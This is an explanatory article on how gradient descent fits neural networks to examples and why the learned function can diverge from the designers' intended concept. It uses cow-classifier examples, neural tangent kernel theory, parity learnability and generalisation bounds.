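# Gradient descent as function approximation, and why the learned function can differ from the intended concept

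## What are the learned function and the intended concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the network's outputs agree with the outputs in a set of examples. The *learned function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes after training. It covers every possible input, although the examples cover only a few. The *intended concept* is the rule that the designers wanted the network to apply, such as "answer yes if the photograph shows a cow". In everyday use the two often agree closely enough that nobody notices a difference, but they can disagree, sometimes on inputs that a person would find easy.

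Designers accept this risk because they often cannot write the rule themselves, as a programmer does in ordinary software. Manning's textbook chapter *What is deep learning?* describes machine learning as discovering the rule from input data and examples of the expected output.

### A model as a function with adjustable numbers

The usual notation for a model is f(x; w). In a classifier of cow photographs, x is one photograph, stored as a long list of brightness values, and w is the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers, of which a large network has billions. The output is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the photograph shows a cow. Each setting of w gives a different function, so before training the network represents a family of functions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe training as using a score to select one member of such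 a family. Their description also covers agents that learn from rewards, where the input is the history of the agent's observations and the output is an action, and language models, where the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

An *example* is a pair: an input xᵢ and a *label* yᵢ, here 1 for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". The examples available for training form the *training set*. A *loss* ℓ scores one output against one label, with lower scores for better answers. For yes-or-no questions a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label then costs 0.105, an undecided 0.5 costs 0.693, and a confidently wrong 0.1 costs 2.303. The *training loss* is the average over all n examples:

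L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Gradient descent lowers the loss L by changing w in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces L fastest. The only information about cows in the formula for L comes from the n photographs and their n labels.

### Training data, test data and other data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the cow photographs as a thought experiment. Most cows in the training set stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape instead of the animal and fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Later papers sometimes describe this as an experiment that was actually run. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows, but the paper it cites, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), presents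 a dataset of images from twenty camera traps that monitor animal populations. The cow example is best treated as an illustration, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a training set of 1,000 photographs divides as follows.

| | On grass | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| No cow | 50 | 450 |

The 50 cows that are not on grass stand in barns, in yards and on roads. None stands on sand.

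The rule "grass means cow" is right on 900 of these photographs. A model that outputs 0.9 when it detects grass and 0.1 otherwise has a training loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for a model that always outputs 0.5. Background colour alone therefore removes more than half of the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes it as a very easy signal that "barely hurts the loss". But the same table also contains evidence against the grass rule. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes this point about a similar dataset, arguing that if only 80% of the cow pictures contain grass, grass cannot be what "cow" means. The 100 photographs where the grass rule is wrong keep its loss above zero, and the model can reduce the loss further only if its output depends on something else in the picture.

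Designers also set aside some photographs before training, say another 200, to use only for checking. This *held-out test set* shows whether the model can do more than repeat the answers it was trained on. The split is normally random, so both sets are samples from one source, the *training distribution*, with the same frequencies of cows on grass, cows in barns and so on. (Statisticians call such samples i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".) The grass rule would therefore score about 90% on the held-out photographs too. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate a drawback of random splitting with handwritten digits. The original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about what stays constant from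 one writer to the next.

Inputs are *out of distribution* when they come from a different source than the training examples, or when the different kinds of input arrive in different proportions. A cow on a beach is a new kind of photograph for this classifier. A dairy farm that uses the classifier on photographs of its barn supplies a familiar kind, but one that made up only a twentieth of the training set. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, gives a way to construct such inputs deliberately. Tests inside the distribution keep the combinations of task and visual cue that occurred in training, and tests outside it pair tasks and cues in combinations that did not occur. For the cow classifier, the tests outside the distribution would be photographs of cows on sand and of meadows with no cow.

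Arjovsky and colleagues turn the wish for a rule that works elsewhere into a formula. They write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of f under one set of conditions e, which they call an environment, and ask for a function that makes the largest of these losses small:

R^OOD(f) = max over e of Rᵉ(f)

The result depends heavily on which environments the maximum is taken over. The paper allows a very wide set and mentions possible environments without the Sun. No classifier of ordinary photographs could find a cow in total darkness, so someone has to decide which changes in conditions a good rule should withstand. The paper also informally describes a *spurious* correlation as one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. This requires the same kind of judgement, because the designers have to supply expectations that the training set does not determine.

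### Four things under the name "cow"

The claim that a network "has learned what a cow is" can refer to the concept the designers intended, the answers in the training data, the function that training produced, or how the network computes its outputs. People often mix up these meanings when they argue about what a network has learned.

The intended concept is the hardest to pin down, because it usually isn't written down. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses *specification* to mean conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want it to do. The brief describes this as hard for many tasks but fairly easy for some, such as picking the tiles of a picture puzzle that contain a traffic light, though even there it may be unclear whether the pole counts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen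 et al., 2020) makes the stronger claim that intended solutions to complex problems are mostly impossible to formalise, which is why designers turn to examples. It also places the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder".

Designers can still intend a concept they cannot define, because they would recognise clear departures from it. Somebody who cannot define a cow in terms of pixels can look at the beach photograph and know that "no cow" is the wrong answer. The intended concept can also differ from what a person would answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human performance. In that case, the intended concept is closer to "this patient has the disease" than to "a doctor would say so".

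The intended concept may be undefined in borderline cases. Merriam-Webster's *Cow* entry for children lists two senses: the adult female of cattle or of various other large animals, such as elephants and whales, and any domestic bovine regardless of sex or age. A bull is a cow only in the second sense, and a female elephant only in the first. Neither sense makes clear whether a plastic cow outside a butcher's shop counts, and two designers may disagree about it or have no opinion until someone asks. For a photograph of the plastic cow, it makes little sense to ask whether the model has departed from the intended concept. The question does make sense for the live cow on the beach, because everyone involved agrees that it is a cow.

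The *labelled target* is the rule that the answers in the training data follow. People or automatic processes produce those answers under practical limits. For example, PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, has "cow" among its 20 classes. According to slides from Inria, its annotators worked in one session with written guidelines. Under the 2011 guidelines, reproduced in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, they were to label every object in the defined categories unless they were unsure what it was or it was very small, which was left to their discretion. A "cow" in such data is therefore roughly an animal that an annotator recognised as a cow and considered big enough to mark. The rule also covers pictures outside the collection, where the target is the answer the same annotators would have given.

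The learned function is f(x; w) with w at its final values. It has an output for every possible input, and there are enormously many. Even a grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A classifier of colour photographs returns a probability of "cow" even for a beach, an X-ray or random static. Training adjusted w to fit 1,000 other pictures, and the resulting values determine these outputs without any designer choosing them individually.

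Finally, the computation is the sequence of internal steps that leads from input to output. Different computations can produce the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input x first by a and then by b computes 6x whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6, but the middle value is 2x in the first case and x in the second. Adding 0.1 to that middle value changes the output by 0.3 in the first network and by 0.6 in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks, which are larger versions of this toy, and finds that solutions with the same input-output mapping can differ in their sensitivity to noise and in what a simple decoder can read from their inner layers.

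*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a starker pair of four-unit systems. In one system, each unit reads the other three. In the other, each unit after the first copies the one before it. For a suitable choice of input and output unit, both systems return the input two steps later with a probability of about 0.578 from each of the 16 starting states, so no number of trials with that input and output could tell them apart. But a measure of how integrated the units are gives 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the second.

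### Where a gap can open

Let c(x) be the intended concept's answer for a photograph x, t(x) the labelled target's answer, and f(x) the model's output rounded to yes or no. If t(x) = c(x) and f(x) = t(x), then f(x) = c(x). So if the model's answer is wrong, the labelled target differs from the concept at x, the model differs from the labelled target at x, or both. The model can differ from the target on a photograph in the training set or on one outside it, and these cases call for different remedies. A wrong output can therefore originate in three places. A fourth problem involves no wrong output, only an internal computation that is unfit for other uses.

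*The labels may not express the concept.* If the annotators skipped every cow smaller than a thumbnail, a model that matches their labels perfectly will answer "no cow" for a photograph of a distant herd. Fitting the labels more closely does not fix this, because the error is in the labels. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this kind of failure *misspecification*. In terms borrowed from Ortega and Maini, it is a gap between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. For an agent that learns from rewards, the paper includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm in the specification. A labeling error and a failure to fit the labels can also cancel out. If a few annotators mislabel a cow by accident, the trained model may follow the pattern of the other photographs and call it a cow anyway.

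*The model may not fit the labels.* The network may have too few parameters, or training may have stopped too early. Sometimes no function can fit all the labels. If the same photograph appears twice, once labeled "cow" and once "no cow", the best output is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each copy. This is the easiest of the four problems to notice because it shows up in the training loss.

*The model may fit the labels and still differ from the intended concept on other inputs.* If grass, straw and asphalt are the only surfaces under the cows in the training set, the rule "a cattle-shaped animal on grass, straw or asphalt" gives the right answer on all 1,000 training photographs, and very probably on the 200 in the test set. It is wrong about the cow on the beach, even though every label was correct. Shah and colleagues describe the general condition as two settings of the parameters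 that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one a designer gets depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one fitting function to another, and on chance, such as the random starting values of w.

The problem can arise even without pictures or messy data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example from exact mathematics, in which the task is to decide whether two points in a network lie on the same closed loop, exactly half its length apart. On the training inputs, the much shorter rule "are the two points connected?" gives the same answers. A learner biased toward the shortest rule that fits its examples may learn to test only for connection, and its mistakes appear only on inputs where the two rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to classify decision rules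 by which kinds of test they pass.

Training does not necessarily return a wrong function just because one fits the examples. Models often generalise as intended to new photographs from the same source, and in many cases to unfamiliar ones. In 2020, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* reported, based on work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, that plain minimisation of the training loss was still state of the art on many problems that require out-of-distribution generalisation. This is evidence against treating failure as the rule, but it does not show that the learned functions matched the intended concepts, since the best available method can still fail often. The question is therefore when and why training returns a function that differs from the intended concept.

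*The model may give the right outputs by a computation that fails when someone reuses it.* Suppose a cow classifier is correct on every photograph, including those of cows on beaches, but has one internal detector for cows on grass and another for cows anywhere else. Someone then keeps its inner layers and trains a new final layer to detect lame cows, using only pictures taken in pastures. The new layer may rely only on the detector for cows on grass and therefore miss lame cows in a barn.

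*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a cleaner example, which it calls a *reasoning shortcut*. A network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. It can read every pair that adds up to 10 as "8 and 2" and get all the sums right without learning to read digits. If it reads a 6 and a 4 this way, the sum is still correct, but the product of its readings is 16 instead of 24. Training on the sums alone cannot rule out the false readings. According to the paper, one labelled image of each digit would be enough to identify the correct ones.

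## How does gradient descent fit a function to examples?

Gradient descent starts from random parameters and adjusts them repeatedly, often many thousands of times. Only the training examples determine each adjustment. But the model uses the same parameters for every input, so each adjustment also changes its outputs on unlabelled inputs.

### One step of the algorithm

A step begins with the *forward pass*, which computes the output f(x; w) for a training input x from the current parameters w. The loss formula then scores this output against the label y. The next calculation produces the *gradient* ∇L, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. The update moves every parameter against its own number:

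w := w − η · ∇L(w)

The *learning rate* η (the Greek letter eta) is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Changing each of a billion parameters in turn to see its effect would take a billion forward passes. *Backpropagation* finds all the rates in one backward sweep, using the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change along a chain of calculations multiply. Take the earlier toy network with the multipliers a and b. Let h = ax be the middle value, f = bh the output and ½(f − y)² the loss. The sweep runs from the loss back to the input:

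- The loss changes with the output at the rate f − y, which is the error.
- The output changes with b at the rate h, so the gradient for b is (f − y) · h.
- The output changes with h at the rate b, and h changes with a at the rate x, so the gradient for a is (f − y) · b · x.

With a = 2, b = 3, x = 1 and y = 5, the output is 6 and the error is 1. The gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b, so a step with η = 0.01 gives a = 1.97 and b = 2.98, and the output falls to 5.8706. A network with a = 1 and b = 6 starts with the same output on every input, but its gradient is 6 for a and 1 for b, and a step of the same size lowers its output to 5.6306. What a network learns next therefore depends on how it computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

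Software computes the derivatives for networks of any size. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes neural networks as programs with adjustable parameters, which a computer can differentiate automatically from end to end, even when they contain branches and loops.

A gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small random batch B of examples at each step:

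w := w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in B

If every example is equally likely to enter the batch, this estimate equals the full gradient on average, and its random error shrinks as the batch grows. In the invented set of 1,000 cow photographs, a batch of 50 contains five photographs where the grass rule fails on average, but one batch may contain two and another nine. Twenty such batches make one *epoch*, a full pass through the training set.

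Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained for 70 epochs with batches of 128, or about 27,000 updates. They also lowered the learning rate during training and used *momentum*, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Such refinements are common. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

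### Predicting the next word

Language models learn by the same procedure. The input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or word fragment). The label y is the token that actually comes next, so the labels come from the text itself, and a passage of 1,000 tokens yields 999 examples. The loss is the same logarithmic loss used for the cow classifier. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes the mask that limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions, which lets a model train on all positions of a passage without access to the answers.

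Suppose the text is "The cow stood in the meadow" and the vocabulary for the last place has only four tokens: "meadow", "barn", "road" and "sea". The network computes a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the four scores are equal, each token has a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.386. The gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, which gives −0.75 for "meadow" and 0.25 for each of the others. If the scores were themselves the parameters, one step with η = 1 would raise the probability of "meadow" to 0.475 and lower the loss to 0.744. In a real model the scores depend on billions of parameters, and backpropagation uses these four numbers to compute the gradient for each parameter, layer by layer from the last to the first.

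The labelled target here is the text that people wrote next, whether or not it is true. Halverson notes that developers usually then train the model on instructions and with rewards. This later training adjusts the same parameters.

### A complete example with two features

A model with two parameters is small enough to follow to the end of training. Its output is

f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ measures the feature that the designers intend the model to use, such as the shape of the animal, and x₂ measures an incidental one, such as the grass behind it. The training set has two examples. The input (1, 3) has the label 1, and the input (−1, −3) has the label −1. In both, the incidental feature is exactly three times the intended one, so unlike the cow photographs these data contain no exceptions. The loss is half the squared error, the weights start at (0, 0), and η is 0.05.

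The gradient on one example is the error times the input, (f − y) · (x₁, x₂). At the start, the output for (1, 3) is 0 and the error is −1, so the gradient is (−1, −3). For (−1, −3), the error is 1 and the gradient is again (−1, −3). Both examples give the same gradient, so it doesn't matter which one a batch contains. The first step moves the weights to (0.05, 0.15).

The output for (1, 3) is now 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.5, half of what the label requires. Each further step halves the remaining error:

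| Steps taken | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 3) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.875 | 0.008 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The factor of one half comes from the learning rate. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 10η, where 10 is the squared length of the input, 1² + 3². With η = 0.1, the model would fit both examples in one step. With η = 0.2, the error would change sign at every step without shrinking, and the weights would alternate between (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.6). With a larger η, the error would grow.

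The final weights are (0.1, 0.3), and the training loss is zero. Weights of (1, 0), which ignore the incidental feature, would also give zero loss, but every step here is along (1, 3). The resulting model gives the wrong sign when the two features disagree.

### How other inputs get their outputs

The same arithmetic gives the model's answer on inputs outside the training set. Suppose that a step uses one example x with label y and half the squared error as the loss. The step changes the parameters by −η · (f(x) − y) · ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x responds to each parameter. The output at another input x′ responds to the same parameters at the rates in ∇f(x′). To first order, which means ignoring terms that become negligible for small steps, its change is

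Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (f(x) − y) · (∇f(x′) · ∇f(x))

The last factor is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. It is large and positive when the two outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways, zero when their responses are unrelated, and negative when a change that raises one output lowers the other.

In the two-feature model, ∇f(x) is the input x, and the formula is exact. The first step on (1, 3), where the error is −1, raises the output there by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The same step can also change the output at inputs the model was given no labels for. At (1, −3), where the intended feature is the same and the incidental one is reversed, the inner product with (1, 3) is 1 − 9 = −8, so the output falls by 0.4. At (3, −1), the inner product is zero, so the output doesn't change.

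Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the inner product. The *neural tangent kernel* is

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

When a step uses all n training examples, their effects add up:

Δf(x′) ≈ −(η/n) · Σᵢ K(x′, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error. The formula does not include the correct answer at x′. When a cow classifier trains on a photograph of a cow in a pasture, its output for an empty pasture also changes, by an amount that depends on how much its outputs for the two photographs depend on the same parameters. The formula gives the intended result when inputs that share a concept also have overlapping gradients, but the training loss does not ensure that they do.

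### When the kernel stays constant

In the two-feature model, the kernel is x′ · x regardless of the weights, so it never changes. In the toy network that computes abx, the kernel is (a² + b²) · x′x. For x = x′ = 1, this is 13 when a = 2 and b = 3, and 37 when a = 1 and b = 6, which is why the single step lowered the outputs by about 0.13 and 0.37 respectively. Training changes a and b, so it also changes the kernel and therefore how the next correction affects other inputs.

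Jacot and colleagues proved that this change disappears as the *width* of every hidden layer, meaning its number of units, grows without bound. In their setup, the starting parameters are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and each unit's summed input is divided by the square root of the width of the layer below. In the limit, the kernel no longer depends on the random draw, only on the depth of the network, the kind of unit and the spread of the starting values. Under technical conditions that squared-error training meets, it also stays constant over any fixed training time. So many parameters contribute to the output that each has to move only slightly, and the gradients at the end are almost the same as at the start. Halverson calls this the *lazy regime*.

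With a constant kernel and the squared error, the end of training has an exact formula. Averaged over random starts, the output at x′ is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that the kernel fixes in advance. For a single training example the formula reduces to

f(x′) = y · K(x′, x) / K(x, x)

For the two-feature model and the input (1, −3), this gives 1 × (−8)/10 = −0.8, the same result as the final weights give, 0.1 − 0.9. The second training example is the mirror image of the first, so it adds no information. In the lazy regime, someone who knew the architecture, the starting distribution and the examples could therefore calculate the average learned function without training any network.

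Halverson objects that a network with a constant kernel cannot learn features. Its hidden layers stay close to their random starting state, so a unit that barely responds to horns at the start will still barely respond to them after training. He thinks this constant-kernel limit therefore cannot be the main reason deep learning works. Jacot and colleagues make the milder claim that, in the same limit, each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but the combined change is significant and lets the lower layers contribute to the fit.

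Chizat and colleagues showed that whether a network's training is lazy depends on how its output is scaled, not on width alone. If a model's output is zero at the start, multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazy even in a small network, because tiny parameter changes then produce large changes in the output. A very wide network with one hidden layer can avoid lazy training if its output is the sum over its m hidden units divided by m, because the units' weights still change appreciably. Dividing by √m instead makes training lazy as m grows. In tests on synthetic data, the lazy version generalized poorly at large m, while the test error of the other version stayed near zero.

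Chizat and colleagues also compared ordinary image classifiers with lazy versions of the same networks on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% accuracy on test images with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A widened ResNet, another standard design, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap arises because the lazy networks fit even the training images poorly, with accuracies of only 61.0% and 55.0%. The researchers attribute this to a badly conditioned problem, in which progress in some directions is extremely slow. They also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%. The comparison shows that these successful networks did not train lazily, but it is weaker evidence about the best accuracy a constant kernel could achieve.

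Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They tracked the kernel during normal training of image classifiers and found that it changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then more steadily. To measure how much these changes helped, they trained a network normally up to a chosen moment, froze its kernel and continued training from there. Within three or four epochs, the new kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. A kernel frozen after 15% to 45% of the training time did as well as full training. The data had therefore changed how corrections spread between inputs, mostly early on. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds both regimes in a much simpler model, where two scaling exponents determine whether the kernel becomes constant as the model grows or keeps changing substantially.

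In either regime, the first-order formula holds for each small step if it uses the current kernel. Outside the lazy regime, however, we cannot predict the final function from the initial kernel.

### What a network can represent

Gradient descent can fail to fit the examples because no parameter setting fits them, or because one does but training does not reach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, separates the question of which functions an architecture can approximate efficiently from the question of why gradient methods find useful solutions.

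The best-known result about representation is the *universal approximation theorem*. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, and others later extended it to other kinds of unit. For any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from g by less than ε everywhere on that set. The hidden units must apply a continuous function that is not a polynomial, and the network can have as many of them as the tolerance requires.

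For one input, *ReLU* units make the construction easy to follow. A ReLU unit outputs r(z) = max(0, z), so it is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Three of them make a triangular bump:

bump(x) = [r(x − c + s) − 2r(x − c) + r(x − c − s)] / s

This function is zero up to c − s, rises to 1 at c, returns to zero at c + s and stays there. We can approximate g by placing bumps at regular intervals s and multiplying each one by the value of g at its centre. Their sum joins those values with straight lines. For g(x) = x² between 0 and 1, eleven bumps at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 keep the error below 0.003, and narrower bumps reduce it further.

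With more inputs, the construction is less direct and the number of units it needs rises steeply. A grid with eleven points along each direction has 121 points for two inputs and about 26 billion for ten. Many functions need far fewer units than such a grid suggests, but the theorem doesn't specify how many. Halverson lists this as one of the theorem's two limitations, along with its lack of a method for finding the parameters.

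The theorem has further limits for a concept such as "cow". A rule that jumps from no to yes is not continuous, so the theorem applies only to a smoothed version of it. The construction also uses the value of g at every grid point, whereas training supplies labels for a few inputs. The theorem therefore rules out one explanation for a wrong answer on the beach photograph, that no network could have represented a better rule, but it does not show whether training would find such a network.

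*Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* (Yarotsky, 2024) shows that gradient descent can fail to learn a target even when the model can represent it closely. The paper treats a target as a point in a space of d dimensions and training as a continuous descent from a fixed start. A model with one parameter traces a curve through this space. The curve can wind so densely that it passes near every target in a region, but gradient descent follows it only until the distance to the target stops falling, which may happen far from the target. When d is two or more, the targets that a one-parameter model can learn have zero total volume.

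More generally, if a model has fewer parameters than the target has dimensions, there are unlearnable targets arbitrarily close to every target. But Yarotsky also constructs models with two parameters that learn all targets except a set of arbitrarily small probability. The construction needs infinitely many nested stages and does not resemble an ordinary network, but it shows that the number of parameters alone does not determine which targets gradient descent will learn.

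### Parity, a target that gradients barely reveal

*Parity* is a simple rule that ordinary networks can represent but have great difficulty learning. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. For example, if the secret positions are the first and third, 101 has the label 1 and 100 has the label −1.

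In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to predict the parity of a random subset of its d input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent every parity on d bits. But high accuracy became harder to reach as d increased, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

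The explanation lies in how little the gradient depends on the secret subset. Write p for the network's output, h for the parity and E for the average over all inputs. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

E[(p − h) · ∇p] = E[p · ∇p] − E[h · ∇p]

Only the second term involves the target, and it measures the correlation between the parity and the network's sensitivities to its parameters. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square. There are 2ᵈ parities to share this total. Hence, if G² bounds the average squared length of ∇p at the current parameters,

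variance of the gradient across the parities ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that varies with the target parity has a typical size of at most G/32,768. So at any given setting of the parameters, the gradient points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct. The bound applies to any architecture whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, and a wider or deeper network helps only if it increases G enormously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this obstacle differs from the more familiar problem of training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

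Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and 30 independent equations are enough to identify the subset exactly. Gradient descent has difficulty finding the subset because it averages gradients over many examples. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, but averaging removes nearly all information about the rule behind the labels.

This is also why the result does not prove that SGD cannot learn parity. The formal failure theorem assumes a method that receives each average gradient with a tiny arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that SGD could efficiently learn a random parity from a carefully built starting network, even if the builder did not know the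 subset. The random choice of the subset also matters, because a designer who knows the rule in advance can choose an architecture that suits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention, for example, that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits.

Extra labels can help where a larger network does not. In another experiment from the same paper, each input was k small images, each showing a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks trained only on this final label learned slowly, and for larger k they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a label did much better after only 2,500 steps.

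### Targets that SGD can learn

Later research examines which target functions gradient descent can learn. A *sparse parity* depends on only k of the n input bits. With n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible subsets, compared with about a billion when the subset can have any size. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that a variety of networks learn sparse parities in a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. This is close to the known lower limit for *statistical query* methods, which can use averages over the data but not individual examples.

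Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly. Barak's analysis shows that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start. SGD steadily amplifies this difference rather than searching at random for the right subset, but the progress does not show in the loss or the error rate. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) studies the same phenomenon with a minimal model intended to cover both sudden learning and the smooth improvement that comes with scale.

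A complicated target can also become learnable because it contains simpler parts. If the bits take the values 1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Compare two targets on 30 bits:

- the single product x₁x₂···x₁₀
- the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + ··· + x₁x₂···x₁₀

The single product is one of about 30 million products of ten bits, and each of its factors alone is uncorrelated with the label. The sum contains the same product, along with easier terms that lead to it. In the sum, x₁ alone correlates with the label, so gradient descent can learn it first. A network that already computes x₁ needs only one more factor to obtain x₁x₂, and so on up to the full product. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) define a general class of such functions and prove that a gradient-based method can learn them in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The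 proof covers a special method that trains the network layer by layer, adjusting individual parameters. The evidence for ordinary SGD comes from experiments, in which standard ResNets also learned staircase functions.

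## What does a low training loss leave undecided?

Gradient descent reaches a low training loss on many targets, though it makes almost no progress on large random parities. A low training loss limits how many of the training examples the model can get wrong. Combined with statistical arguments, it also supports conclusions about new inputs from the same source as the training examples, but it doesn't determine the model's answers on other inputs.

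### An average weighted by frequency

Because the training loss is an average, each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If nₖ of the n examples are of kind k, and Lₖ is the average loss on those examples, then

L = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Lₖ

On the 1,000 cow photographs, a model could give the correct label a probability of 0.1 for the 50 cows away from grass and 0.99 for all the others. It would miss every cow in a barn, in a yard or on a road, but its loss would be 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.05 × 2.303 = 0.125, well under half the grass rule's 0.325. Cows on sand have a weight of zero, so the model's output for them would not affect the loss.

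A low average loss does limit the number of training errors. With yes-or-no labels, a wrong answer means the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.5 or less, so the loss on that photograph is at least 0.693. A training loss of 0.01 therefore allows at most 14 errors in 1,000 training photographs, and a loss below 0.0006 allows none.

### What a held-out test adds

Designers care about more than these 1,000 photographs. The *risk* of a function f is its expected loss on a fresh example from the training distribution P:

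R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can calculate R, because nobody knows P. Training instead minimizes the average loss over the sample, a method called *empirical risk minimization*. The difference between the error on the sample and the error on the distribution is the *generalization gap*. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theory of this gap depends on the substantial assumption that future examples come independently from the same P as the training examples.

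The sample average would be an unbiased estimate of the risk for a function fixed before seeing the examples, but training chooses the function because it does well on those examples. If 1,024 rules each assign yes-or-no answers by coin flips, on average one of them will get ten out of ten examples right. A learner that selects this rule has a training error of zero and an expected error of one half on everything else.

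Classical theory accounts for this selection effect using *capacity*, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough relative to it, the gap is probably small for every function in the class at once, including the one that training selects.

A held-out test avoids the selection effect more directly, because the test photographs were not used to choose the parameters. If the classifier gets 180 of 200 held-out photographs right, its accuracy on the training distribution is probably between 86% and 94%. Even a perfect score would not rule out errors, since a model with an error rate of 1.5% would get all 200 right about one time in twenty. The estimate also becomes biased if designers try many models on the same test set and keep the best one.

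More test photographs make the estimate more precise, but it still only estimates average error on P. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover performance on a particular photograph, a rare kind of photograph or beach photographs.

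### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose a classifier receives only three yes-or-no facts about a photograph: whether it contains horns, an udder and grass. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Labels for six distinct inputs fix six of the eight answers, which leaves 2² = 4 functions that fit. These four cover every combination of answers on the two unlabelled inputs, so the labels don't determine either answer. Labelling a seventh input would halve the number of functions that fit, while repeating a labelled example would eliminate none.

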